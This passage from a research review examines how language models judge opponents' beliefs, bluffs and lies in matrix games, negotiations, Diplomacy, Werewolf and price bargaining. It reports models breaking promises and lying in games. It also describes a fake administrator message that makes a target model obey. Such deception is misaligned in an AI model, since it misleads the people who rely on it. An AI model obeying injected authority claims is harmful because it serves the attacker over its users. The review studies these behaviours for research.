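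An agent with this weakness might take too long to notice that a counterpart who carried out its early threats has started bluffing. The matrix games didn't test that directly, because the opponents never changed their strategy. Against such opponents, underreacting late in the game may do little harm, since the early rounds have already provided most of the evidence.

### Better play in 95% of games

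To see how well the models used their estimates, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each one. If b(a′) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the number of points the model then gets for playing a, the best response is the action that maximises

Σ b(a′) × u(a, a′).

In about 95% of 1,000 matrix games, the model would have had a higher expected payoff if it had played the best response to its internal estimate. The models also did worse than they would have by playing the best responses to their spoken estimates. Sobotka and colleagues call this failure to act on one's own estimate a belief-action gap.

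On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34, while the best response to its internal estimate would have scored about 97.

But not all of this gap comes from ignoring a judgment about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, playing B earns 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, while playing A earns 4.2 and 4.4. A model that plays A in this game has failed to use the payoff table, whatever it predicted about the opponent.

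Llama was also biased toward the letter A. When A was the best response, it often gave A a probability above 0.9, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the bias followed the letter rather than the first option.

The figure is also specific to these three models, which had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the best response to its spoken estimate would have raised payoffs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. This suggests that newer models have largely closed the gap in the simplest games, but it can return when the choice gets slightly harder.

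### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe might find information that plays no part in the model's decision. The probe might even infer the opponent's intention itself, since the opponent's past moves are all in the instructions and the hidden state could contain a record of them.

Sobotka and colleagues tested this by fitting the same kind of formula directly to the moves and payoffs, without the model. The formula did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probe did much better on both, so the model must have computed some of the information the probe read. For the opponent's strategy, the formula did almost as well as the probe, because estimating the strategy mostly means counting past moves. The 95% figure is based on this strategy estimate, so it may reflect little more than that count.

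The researchers then tried to change the model's choices by adding the probe's weights to its hidden state, which should shift its estimate toward a different opponent. If the model uses the estimate, it should play more as it does when it actually faces that opponent. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it happened about half the time, so there was no clear effect.

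The estimate therefore has only a small influence on choices in the matrix games, even though it is still present when the model decides. A probe could still find it in the final layers, where the model forms its action.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't undermine their finding, because the failure they describe is that the model doesn't use accurate information available when it chooses. This is a fair defence of the payoff result, which doesn't depend on what the model does internally. But if the model never used the estimate, "belief" is a strong word for what the probe finds. The model would have overlooked evidence, which is different from judging its opponent correctly and then acting against that judgment.

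Good play also does not show that a model has identified its opponent's type. In the version where the types differed only in their payoffs, the opponent's type was hardest to find in the hidden state. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to past moves and the payoff table without identifying the type.

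### Knowing more and bargaining no better

Experimenters can tell a model what its counterpart wants, so that they don't have to work out what it has inferred. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and model. Each side had private priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers told one or both sides what the other cared about most. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each side from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

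| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, while the seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error. The information therefore did not appear to help sellers, but the evidence that it hurt them is weak. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

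Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs correctly named one of the seller's five main priorities and the direction the seller wanted. This isn't surprising, since the buyers' instructions included those priorities, but it means that ignorance of them can't explain the results.

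When an agent's offer moved toward something it thought the other side wanted, the agent usually got little or nothing in return on its own priorities. Sellers were especially accommodating, and when the two sides wanted different options for something like the model or the warranty, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. In sedan deals, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

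The researchers then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give and something to ask for in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's reversed the change the buyer had just proposed.

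The instructions may have contributed to these results, because an agent that made concessions to secure a deal was partly following them. Informed agents were told to use the other side's priorities as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. But they were also told that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. That point was the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any deal was above it.

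### Beliefs that don't steer

A model's stated beliefs may also have little to do with what it does next. The main version of Cui and Lin's system, BOND, chooses an action using the probabilities it assigns to the other person's possible rankings. A small model that imitates it writes out probabilities, then an action and a message. To test whether the action depended on the probabilities, Cui and Lin replaced the small model's probabilities with complete certainty in one ranking and let it continue.

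Inserting the true ranking changed the action on 1.5% of turns, and inserting a false one changed it on 1.8%. Most turns are ordinary conversation, where the ranking probably matters little, and only 181 of the 1,054 turns involved a decision about an offer. Even if every change had happened on one of those 181 turns, only about one decision in ten would have changed. When inserting the true ranking did change the action, it moved the model closer to what the human negotiator had done in five cases and further away in eleven.

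Cui and Lin also compared the model's decisions with what its own stated probabilities recommended. The decision matched the recommendation in 49 of 116 cases when the model's top-rated ranking was correct and in 27 of 65 when it was wrong, or about 42% in both groups. The model therefore followed its stated beliefs no more closely when they were right than when they were wrong.

The likely reason is that the small model learned to write plausible probabilities and actions directly from the dialogue, without learning to derive the actions from the probabilities. It didn't need to derive them, since a version trained without any probabilities agreed slightly more often with people's decisions to accept or reject an offer. This also suggests that knowing the exact ranking wasn't very useful for the decisions in this test.

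### Spotting a saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple guidance can sometimes help an agent use what it knows. Five agents negotiate over projects in a series of 20 games, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. A deal needs four of the five votes, so this saboteur can't block one alone, and every game has at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept.

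After each game, the agents score how much they trust one another. They keep these scores for the next game but not the conversation. The researchers compared three scoring methods. In the first, the agent counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, and a program turns the counts into a score. In the second, the agent applies a fixed rubric, and in the third, it chooses its own criteria. When two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, all three methods gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game.

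Having these scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals. To see whether the agents were ignoring useful information, Sarker and colleagues replayed the games with the scores that Grok 4.1 Fast agents had formed, and added advice on how to use trust when proposing and voting. The table shows the results for groups with one hard bargainer, where agents with no trust scores had reached a deal in 45.5% of games.

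| How agents scored trust | Deals with scores alone | Deals with the same scores and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of good and bad acts | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The advice seems to have helped partly because the scores were informative. With the same advice but a neutral score for everyone, agents reached a deal in 49.0% of games. With random scores, they reached one in 55.5%, so advice to act on trust may have some effect even when the trust is misplaced. In groups with two hard bargainers, the improvements were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The advice also did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though its scores were often more accurate than Grok's.

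In their reasoning, some honest agents correctly expected the saboteur to vote against a deal, but then concluded that the deal was bound to fail. They voted no or stopped trying, even though the deal could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

It isn't clear why advice worked here when the trade plans in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales did not. Using trust may be a simpler task. An agent deciding how to vote can give more weight to a proposal from someone it trusts. To trade well over ten terms, an agent has to remember what it has already gained and anticipate how the other side will respond.

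### Three readings of one judgment

An agent's stated probability, internal estimate and choice may therefore not match, and an experiment that measures only one may misdiagnose the agent. The table shows how the same choice can have different explanations. It uses the earlier example of a threat that is 57% likely to be real, with the added assumption that the observer should give way whenever that chance is above 50%.

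| Stated probability | Internal estimate | Choice | What the readings suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | Stands firm | The agent misjudged the threat and acted on its misjudgment |
| 57% | 57% | Stands firm | The agent judged the threat correctly but didn't act on it |
| 45% | 57% | Stands firm | Better information was available, but neither the answer nor the choice reflects it |
| 45% | 57% | Gives way | The choice was right despite a wrong answer |

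Better information about threats would help the agent in the top row, but would probably do nothing for the one below it.

Asking an agent to state a probability may also change the choice it makes next. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's internal estimate into its instructions, the model's play changed considerably, though its payoffs didn't consistently improve. Experimenters can avoid this by asking for the probability in a separate copy of the conversation and letting the original continue. They can also change the stated probability, as Cui and Lin did, to see whether the choice changes too.

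Outside researchers usually can't obtain the internal estimate for the leading commercial models, because the companies don't give them access to the hidden states. They have to rely on what the agent says and does.

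## Detecting lies and bluffs in Diplomacy, hidden-role games and poker

The board game Diplomacy makes it unusually easy to compare what players say with what they do. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 cities called supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Each turn, players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then write orders for their armies and fleets. All orders take effect simultaneously, and there are no dice. The larger force wins a battle and ties go to the defender, so a player who wants to advance often needs a neighbour's unit to support the attack. The neighbour can promise that support and then order the same unit to invade the player's territory. The rules don't enforce the promise, and the victim learns the truth too late to change their own orders.

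Lies in Diplomacy are typically false offers of help rather than threats, so the game tests how well players judge intentions more than how well they judge resolve.

### Clues before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 249 online Diplomacy games containing 145,000 messages. They defined a friendship as two players repeatedly supporting each other's units, and a betrayal as one of them then turning hostile. They matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length that did not end in betrayal, and used only messages sent while both players still appeared friendly.

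In one exchange, Germany proposes a joint campaign and Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria then invades Germany. Austria's reply fits a general pattern in which future betrayers were more positive than their victims and slightly more polite, but talked less about future plans. A simple classifier that used such cues could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance.

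The victims did no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal, but as Niculae and colleagues acknowledge, this follows from how they built the dataset. A player who sees a betrayal coming will stop helping or attack first, so the dataset doesn't count that friendship as betrayed. The study shows that messages contain a little information about a coming betrayal, but it can't show how often players notice that one is coming.

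### Asking the liars

Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected the labels mentioned earlier for *It Takes Two to Lie*. Diplomacy players marked their own messages as honest or deceptive and said whether they believed each message they received. The data cover 12 games and 17,289 messages. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 of the messages as lies (4.9%). In one lie, Russia tells Turkey that it will move an army from Ukraine to Galicia and asks for support. Turkey replies, truthfully, that it doesn't mind supporting the move.

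Precision and recall measure how well someone spots such lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of lies that the observer flags. The players' own suspicions had a precision of 0.252 and a recall of 0.203, so about three in four suspicions were wrong and about four in five lies went unnoticed. A neural network that Peskov and colleagues trained on the conversations and the two players' relative strength did about as well, with a precision of 0.263 and a recall of 0.171.

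### What would the sender gain?

Wongkamjan and colleagues built CTRL-D, a detector that uses incentives as well as wording. In their main example, Austria is in a weak position and asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian army in Serbia against Turkey. Austria is supposed to hold its position but could instead attack Trieste, where Italy has a unit.

CTRL-D first converts the message into a proposal with two parts: the orders that the sender requests from the recipient, and the orders that the sender promises to give. It then estimates how each player would fare under different combinations of orders. The estimates come from the value function of CICERO, a Diplomacy program that Meta AI introduced in 2022. Let V_r be the value to the recipient and V_s the value to the sender. CTRL-D calculates three differences:

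bait = V_r(request, promise) − V_r(own plan, promise)

switch = V_r(request, promise) − V_r(request, betrayal)

edge = V_s(request, betrayal) − V_s(own plan, betrayal).

The first term in each bracket is the recipient's action, and the second is the sender's. The bait, 0.054 in the example, is what Italy gains by supporting Serbia instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria keeps its word. The switch, 0.102, is what Italy loses if it helps and Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding. The edge, 0.011, is how much better Austria's attack turns out when Italy helps in Serbia instead of attacking Vienna.

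Finally, a small neural network uses these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to estimate the probability that the message is a lie. The researchers trained it on 1,844 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games and tested it on 1,000 others, of which 80 were lies.

| Observer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Players themselves | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
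| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D, explicit proposals only | 0.868 | 0.413 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. On a larger collection of games, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of its flags. They checked whether senders' final orders matched their proposals, so this figure measures broken promises rather than lies.

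The detector missed 61 lies. In 41 of those messages it had no proposal to evaluate, and in the other 20 the conversion from English went wrong. It is much better suited to proposals such as "support my army and I will hold" than to false excuses or feigned friendship. It's unclear how much the incentives contribute, because the comparison has no version of CTRL-D trained on wording alone.

None of the three differences measures the sender's temptation to lie, which would be

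V_s(request, betrayal) − V_s(request, promise).

A sender can do better by keeping its word even when betrayal would hurt the recipient and the recipient's help would make betrayal more profitable. Even a sender who is tempted may be honest. CTRL-D's one false alarm was a message from Germany, which kept its promise although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the Llama model as a language-only baseline, though it also saw a summary of the board and the orders that CICERO expected the sender to give. When it judged messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them. It often treated any difference between the expected orders and the proposed ones as evidence of a lie, even though a player usually has several reasonable options. In the second version, the rule was to flag a message if at least as many orders differed as matched. This reduced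 the number of flags, but the model missed nearly all the lies. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even in 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models could do with the same information.

### 92% accuracy without catching a lie

Accuracy (the share of all messages judged correctly) is a misleading score in these games because lies are rare. The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 test messages.

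| Observer | Messages flagged | Lies among them | Honest messages flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |
| CTRL-D | 20 | 19 | 1 | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 455 | 43 | 412 | 55.1% |
| Suspects everything | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8.0% |

An observer who never suspects a lie is right 92% of the time but catches none of the lies. CTRL-D is only 1.8 percentage points more accurate, but it catches nearly a quarter of the lies with almost no false alarms.

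Llama's recall is high by comparison mostly because it flagged so many messages. Picking 455 messages at random would have caught about 36 lies, compared with the 43 it found. It flagged lies slightly more often than honest messages, but the gap is less than twice its standard error, so the model may not have been detecting lies at all. A player who followed its advice would have distrusted nearly half of all honest messages and found it hard to keep an ally.

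### Truth bias

People tend to judge most statements true, which psychologists call truth bias. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 people. On average, participants correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. At these rates, when half of the statements are lies, people judge 54% of statements correctly and call 57% true.

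As with the model judges described earlier, a larger share of the flags would be wrong if lies were rarer. If 50 of 1,000 messages were lies, the same people would catch about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 370 honest messages, so only 6% of their flags would be correct.

The Diplomacy players were far more trusting than this. Their precision and recall imply that they flagged about 4% of messages as lies, assuming that the overall lie rate of 4.9% applies. They were suspicious about as often as they should have been, but of the wrong messages. They would have judged about 93% of messages correctly, compared with about 95% if they had believed every message. Telling them to be more suspicious would have raised their recall, but it wouldn't have helped them distinguish lies from honest messages.

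Whether an agent is too trusting depends on how often the other players lie. An agent that believes 95% of messages may be well calibrated in a game where lies are rare but far too trusting in one where they are common.

### CICERO won without being good at persuasion

CICERO combines a language model with a separate program that plans its moves. It played Diplomacy at a high human level, and press reports credited it with skill in negotiation and trickery. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it deserved that credit in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. People entered their planned orders before each round of talks, so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed those plans.

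CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The supply-centre counts also suggest that it was stronger. As Turkey, for instance, it finished with an average of 6.9 centres, compared with 1.1 for people.

CICERO's messages don't seem to explain this. People changed their orders to follow another person's suggested move 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for CICERO's suggestions. In a further 180 games among copies of CICERO, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

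People also misjudged CICERO. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automatic check found that CICERO broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so to each other in 1.5%. Only about half of the broken commitments it detected were genuine, but the results give no sign that CICERO deserved twice as much suspicion. Markus Zijlstra, one of CICERO's developers, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the program generally did not lie about its plans, because each lie in Diplomacy makes the other player less trusting later. The players knew that some opponents were machines and became good at spotting them, so they may simply have distrusted machines.

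People were no better at judging one another. Of the 2,276 messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five of the suspected messages were marked as lies. If recipients had chosen 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies.

The study did not directly test whether CICERO could detect lies. People's suggestions changed its orders only 8.6% of the time, but it may have resisted honest suggestions as much as deceptive ones, which would make it hard to cooperate with as well as hard to deceive.

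### General-purpose models on the Diplomacy board

CICERO needed special training, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and has the models exchange messages before giving orders. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, and larger models generally did better.

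A model can win more games of Diplomacy without reading its opponents any better. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions rewritten to urge constant attack.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises by four models over eight games each. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the 1.5% for people in the CICERO games, because that figure is a share of all messages, and most messages contain no promise.

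They may also overstate how much the models deceived. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's unit, at rates from 66% to 76%, but kept most promises to stay neutral. Staying neutral only requires not attacking, while giving support requires a valid order, which the models struggled to write. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders in the main test, and the researchers note that support orders were often invalid, so some of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o decided which promises counted as broken, and its answers across three runs on 50 messages agreed with a kappa of only 0.5.

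A separate experiment tested how easily a model could be persuaded. Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, had one round of talks to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Turkey could also send a fake administrator message ordering the recipient to obey. This worked about as often as the best ordinary method and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. But a single small model, Mistral-Small, played all the targets and had no instructions about resisting such tricks.

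*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that in human games, players who discussed specific moves more often tended to gain more supply centres, with a correlation of 0.24. The researchers suggest that such messages act as costly signals, since detailed plans take thought and are risky to reveal. That may be true of honest plans that an enemy could exploit, but a false plan reveals nothing and takes little more than the time to write it, so detail alone doesn't prove sincerity.

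### Do models lie better than they detect lies?

In hidden-role games, some players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolf, the werewolves choose a victim each night, and during the day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. Most villagers know only their own role. *Lies We Can See* notes that in Hoodwinked, a similar text game from 2023, stronger models were better at deceiving mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. Several researchers have since argued that models are better at lying than at catching lies.

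*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure both lying and lie detection. In 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, speakers privately reported whether each of their statements was deceptive, and the other players judged it. Werewolves won 70 games, villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner. The judges had a precision of 71% to 73% and an accuracy of 52%.

The precision is less impressive than it looks because, in the detailed results, speakers called 69.4% of their own statements deceptive. An observer who flagged every statement would have had a precision and an accuracy of 69.4%. Ordinary villagers, who have little reason to lie, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, apparently because they counted caution and holding back. The paper's summary gives different totals and a much lower rate of deception, so the detection scores are hard to interpret.

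By the end of the game, villagers' average suspicion score was 46.0% for werewolves, 53.7% for the Seer, an ally who can secretly check other players' roles, and 51.7% for the Doctor, an ally who can protect people. The villagers were more suspicious of their most useful allies than of their enemies, perhaps because those allies also had secrets to keep.

This is evidence of poor detection, but it doesn't show that the models were good at lying. When models play both sides, the werewolves could win because they lie well, because the villagers are gullible or because the rules favour werewolves. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the lies the same and changing only the judge.

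### Trusting the accuser

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* with 1,224 messages from 200 Werewolf games. In each message, one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. The researchers showed the same messages to 40 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model took the view of a player on the village side and rated both the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf). After reading the message, it reported how far its ratings had moved. The table shows the average change for the accused.

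| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a werewolf | Accuser is a werewolf, largest models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

Models that trusted the accuser believed the accusation as readily when the accuser was a werewolf as when it was a villager. Yang and colleagues think the models failed to consider that a trusted speaker might be lying. That is partly fair, but an observer can't see the accuser's true role, and it should take accusations seriously when it has good reason to trust the accuser. The mistake may have been the earlier decision to trust the werewolf. Without a calculated posterior, we can't tell how far the ratings should have moved.

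On average, models became less suspicious of players who made accusations, even when the accuser was a werewolf. This change is harder to defend. A werewolf can make an accusation as easily as any other player, so an accusation by itself is weak evidence of innocence.

Detection improved with model size, at least up to 120 billion parameters. The largest models, with 30 billion parameters or more, barely changed their rating of a werewolf who made a direct accusation. When they already distrusted the werewolf, they became more suspicious of it and slightly less suspicious of its target. They also separated werewolves from villagers more clearly before reading the message. The study did not include the leading commercial models, so it can't show whether those models still trust the wrong accusers.

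### A werewolf can tell the truth

Many studies avoid labelling individual statements by treating everything a hidden enemy says as a lie. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) does this for Mafia, which is nearly the same game as Werewolf. It has GPT-4-Turbo read a transcript and guess the two mafia members, then uses the number of wrong guesses to measure how well the mafia lied. But a player's role doesn't establish whether a particular statement is false, as *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) points out for Werewolf. A mafia member who says "Sidney voted for Kennedy" may be telling the truth.

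In Avalon, players choose teams for a series of quests, and a hidden minority tries to get onto those teams. Players on the good side also have reasons to lie, because one of them, Merlin, has to stay anonymous. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) therefore tries to detect deceptive messages instead of deceptive players, which is harder because both sides may lie.

In Among Us, crewmates move around a map doing tasks while impostors try to eliminate them, and everyone meets to discuss what happened. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the game's software logs each movement and action alongside the conversation. If a player claims to have been somewhere else during a killing, researchers can check the log. They can't use it to check a claim such as "I think Emma is suspicious", which depends on what the speaker believes.

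### Calling bluffs at the right rate

Poker comes closer to a test of resolve, because a bet puts money behind a claim to hold strong cards. The other player has to call (match the bet and see the cards) or fold (give up the pot). Suppose the pot is $100, the opponent bets $50, and the caller's hand beats any bluff but loses to any real hand. Calling risks $50 to win $150. If q is the probability of a bluff, calling gains on average

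150q − 50(1 − q),

which is positive whenever q is above 25%. A good player may therefore lose most of these calls. If 30% of such bets are bluffs, calling every time loses 70 times out of 100 but still makes $1,000 overall.

The correct calling rate also depends on the opponent. The player should always fold against someone who bluffs with 10% of their bets and always call against someone who bluffs with 40%. An opponent who can adapt can exploit either habit. A bluff risks $50 to win the $100 pot, so it makes money unless the player calls at least two-thirds of the time.

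Testing whether an agent calls bluffs at the right rate requires knowing the opponent's bluffing rate as well as the agent's calls. Sobotka and colleagues used a poker game to test how well models inferred the other players' cards, which doesn't show whether the models call at the right rate.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war game on a partly hidden map and can send each other messages. Near the end of a match, 28% of the losing side's messages threatened something the sender had no means of doing. These bluffs are easy to identify without guessing the sender's intent, because the game's record shows what each side could do. However, the figure only counts the bluffs that models sent. Testing whether models recognize bluffs would require comparing how opponents responded to empty threats and to real ones.

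## Credulity and beliefs about the other side in price bargaining

In price bargaining, each side's hidden information can be a single number. An experimenter who sets that number can directly check an agent's estimate of it, whereas checking an agent's judgment of a promise in Diplomacy is much harder.

Suppose a shopper and a vendor are haggling over a kilogram of rice. The vendor can sell the rice elsewhere for $1.50 and the shopper can buy rice elsewhere for $2.50, so these are their reservation prices. The $1.00 between the two limits is the surplus, and the price decides how they divide it. A common reference point is the price p that maximises the product of the two gains,

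(2.50 − p) × (p − 1.50).

This is $2.00, an even split, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

Now suppose the shopper knows only that the vendor's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. If he guesses $1.90, he overestimates her resolve and may agree to pay $1.95. If he guesses $1.20 instead, he underestimates it and may insist on $1.40, which she will refuse. The vendor can try to raise his estimate by saying that the rice cost her $1.80, which he cannot check.

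### Six kinds of scripted counterpart

Zhang and colleagues put 13 models in this position against the scripted counterparts described earlier. Each model played 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, half as buyer and half as seller. In every round, it made its move and stated its estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency (from 0 to 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

The counterpart's offers follow a rule that an agent could in principle work out. Each new offer covers part of the distance between the last offer and the limit:

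new offer = last offer − λ × (last offer − limit) + random noise.

The fraction λ starts at 0.12 and rises by up to 0.28 with urgency. It is higher for conciliatory counterparts and lower for aggressive ones, and it falls after the agent makes a large concession.

A single concession reveals little about a vendor's urgency or limit. Suppose a neutral rice vendor has just asked for $2.30. If she is in no hurry and her limit is $1.50, she will come down by 0.12 × $0.80, or about 10 cents. If her urgency is 0.5 and her limit is $1.93, she will come down by 0.26 × $0.37, which is also about 10 cents. Later steps separate the two cases because the hurried vendor nears her limit sooner, but noise makes the difference harder to detect.

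The six families of counterpart vary how much the offers and the wording give away.

| Family | What drives its offers | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mainly its own hidden settings | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mainly its own hidden settings | Nothing |
| Expressive | To a large extent, the agent's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | To a large extent, the agent's recent offers | Nothing |
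| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of noise | Its stance, faintly |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining that exploits concessions | Little, because every message applies pressure |

Candid and taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rule and differ only in how they talk, so comparing an agent's results against the two shows the effect of the talk.

### Estimates that don't improve

Zhang and colleagues combine the three estimates into one score:

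belief error = (limit error + urgency error + stance error) / 3.

The limit error is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual limits, as a share of the permitted price range. The urgency error is the absolute difference between estimated and actual urgency on a 0-to-1 scale. The stance error is half the Brier score. Among the 12 frontier models, belief error ranged from 0.212 for Grok 4.20 to 0.271 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

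That score is hard to judge because it averages errors on three different scales. An agent that missed the limit by 10% of the range, missed urgency by 0.25 and guessed uniformly at the stance would score (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.333)/3, or 0.228. That would place it among the better frontier models, even though it knew nothing about the stance. The errors are also unsigned, so they don't show whether agents took their counterparts to be firmer or softer than they were.

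Belief error was also a poor predictor of bargaining performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate estimates but captured 63.9% of the available surplus, compared with 60.1% for Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, captured only 18.9%, though its belief error of 0.251 was lower than that of two frontier models.

For every frontier model, belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, even though seeing many more offers and messages should have improved the agent's estimates. The stance estimate contributed the most to the error.

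An agent may misjudge the counterpart's stance and become more confident in that judgment. If the counterpart is neutral and the agent assigns 50% to aggressive, with the rest split equally among the other stances, the stance error is 0.44. At 80% aggressive, it is 0.73. The agent may also attribute behavior that it caused to the counterpart's stance. The scripted counterpart concedes less after the agent concedes a lot, so a generous agent will see smaller concessions and could conclude that the counterpart is aggressive. States in Jervis's spiral make a similar mistake when they overlook how their own actions look to the other side.

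The mix of negotiations also changes between rounds. Easy ones end early in a deal, so later rounds have a larger share of hard ones, including those where no price could satisfy both sides. Some of the rise may therefore come from this change and not from how agents learn. A cleaner comparison would follow the same negotiations from the first round to the last.

### Friendly words cost money

Informative wording ought to help an agent, or at worst make no difference, since an agent could ignore it and bargain on the prices alone. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect as

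cue penalty = share of surplus when wording is informative − share when it is not.

The result was negative for all 13 models, ranging from −0.009 for GPT-5.4 to −0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The 95% interval excluded zero for nine of the models. In the rice sale, the largest penalty would be about six cents of the one-dollar surplus.

Zhang and colleagues explain that warm messages led agents to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure made their play brittle. This resembles credulity, but the penalty can't show that agents believed anything false. The wording in these families reflects the counterpart's stance, so an agent that takes a friendly message as a sign of a conciliatory seller is right. Its mistake may be to return the friendliness when it could have held out for a better price.

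In a version built on Amazon price histories for 831 products, agents could compare offers with a reference price for each item. The cue penalty moved toward zero for all 11 models tested, by a median of 0.040, a large change given that the penalties never exceeded 0.063.

### The right estimate in the instructions

Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents the exact posterior. In each round, the instructions included the average and 90% interval for the counterpart's limit, the counterpart's likely urgency, and the probability of each stance. Agents in another condition received the true settings. The table shows how much of the gap between the unaided agent and a near-optimal program each kind of help closed, with the remaining gap in the last column.

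| Model | Closed by the posterior | Further closed by the true settings | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Being given a correct posterior barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly hurt GPT-4o-mini. Being given the true settings helped the three stronger models a great deal, and Claude Opus 4.7 then did better than the program, which never sees those settings.

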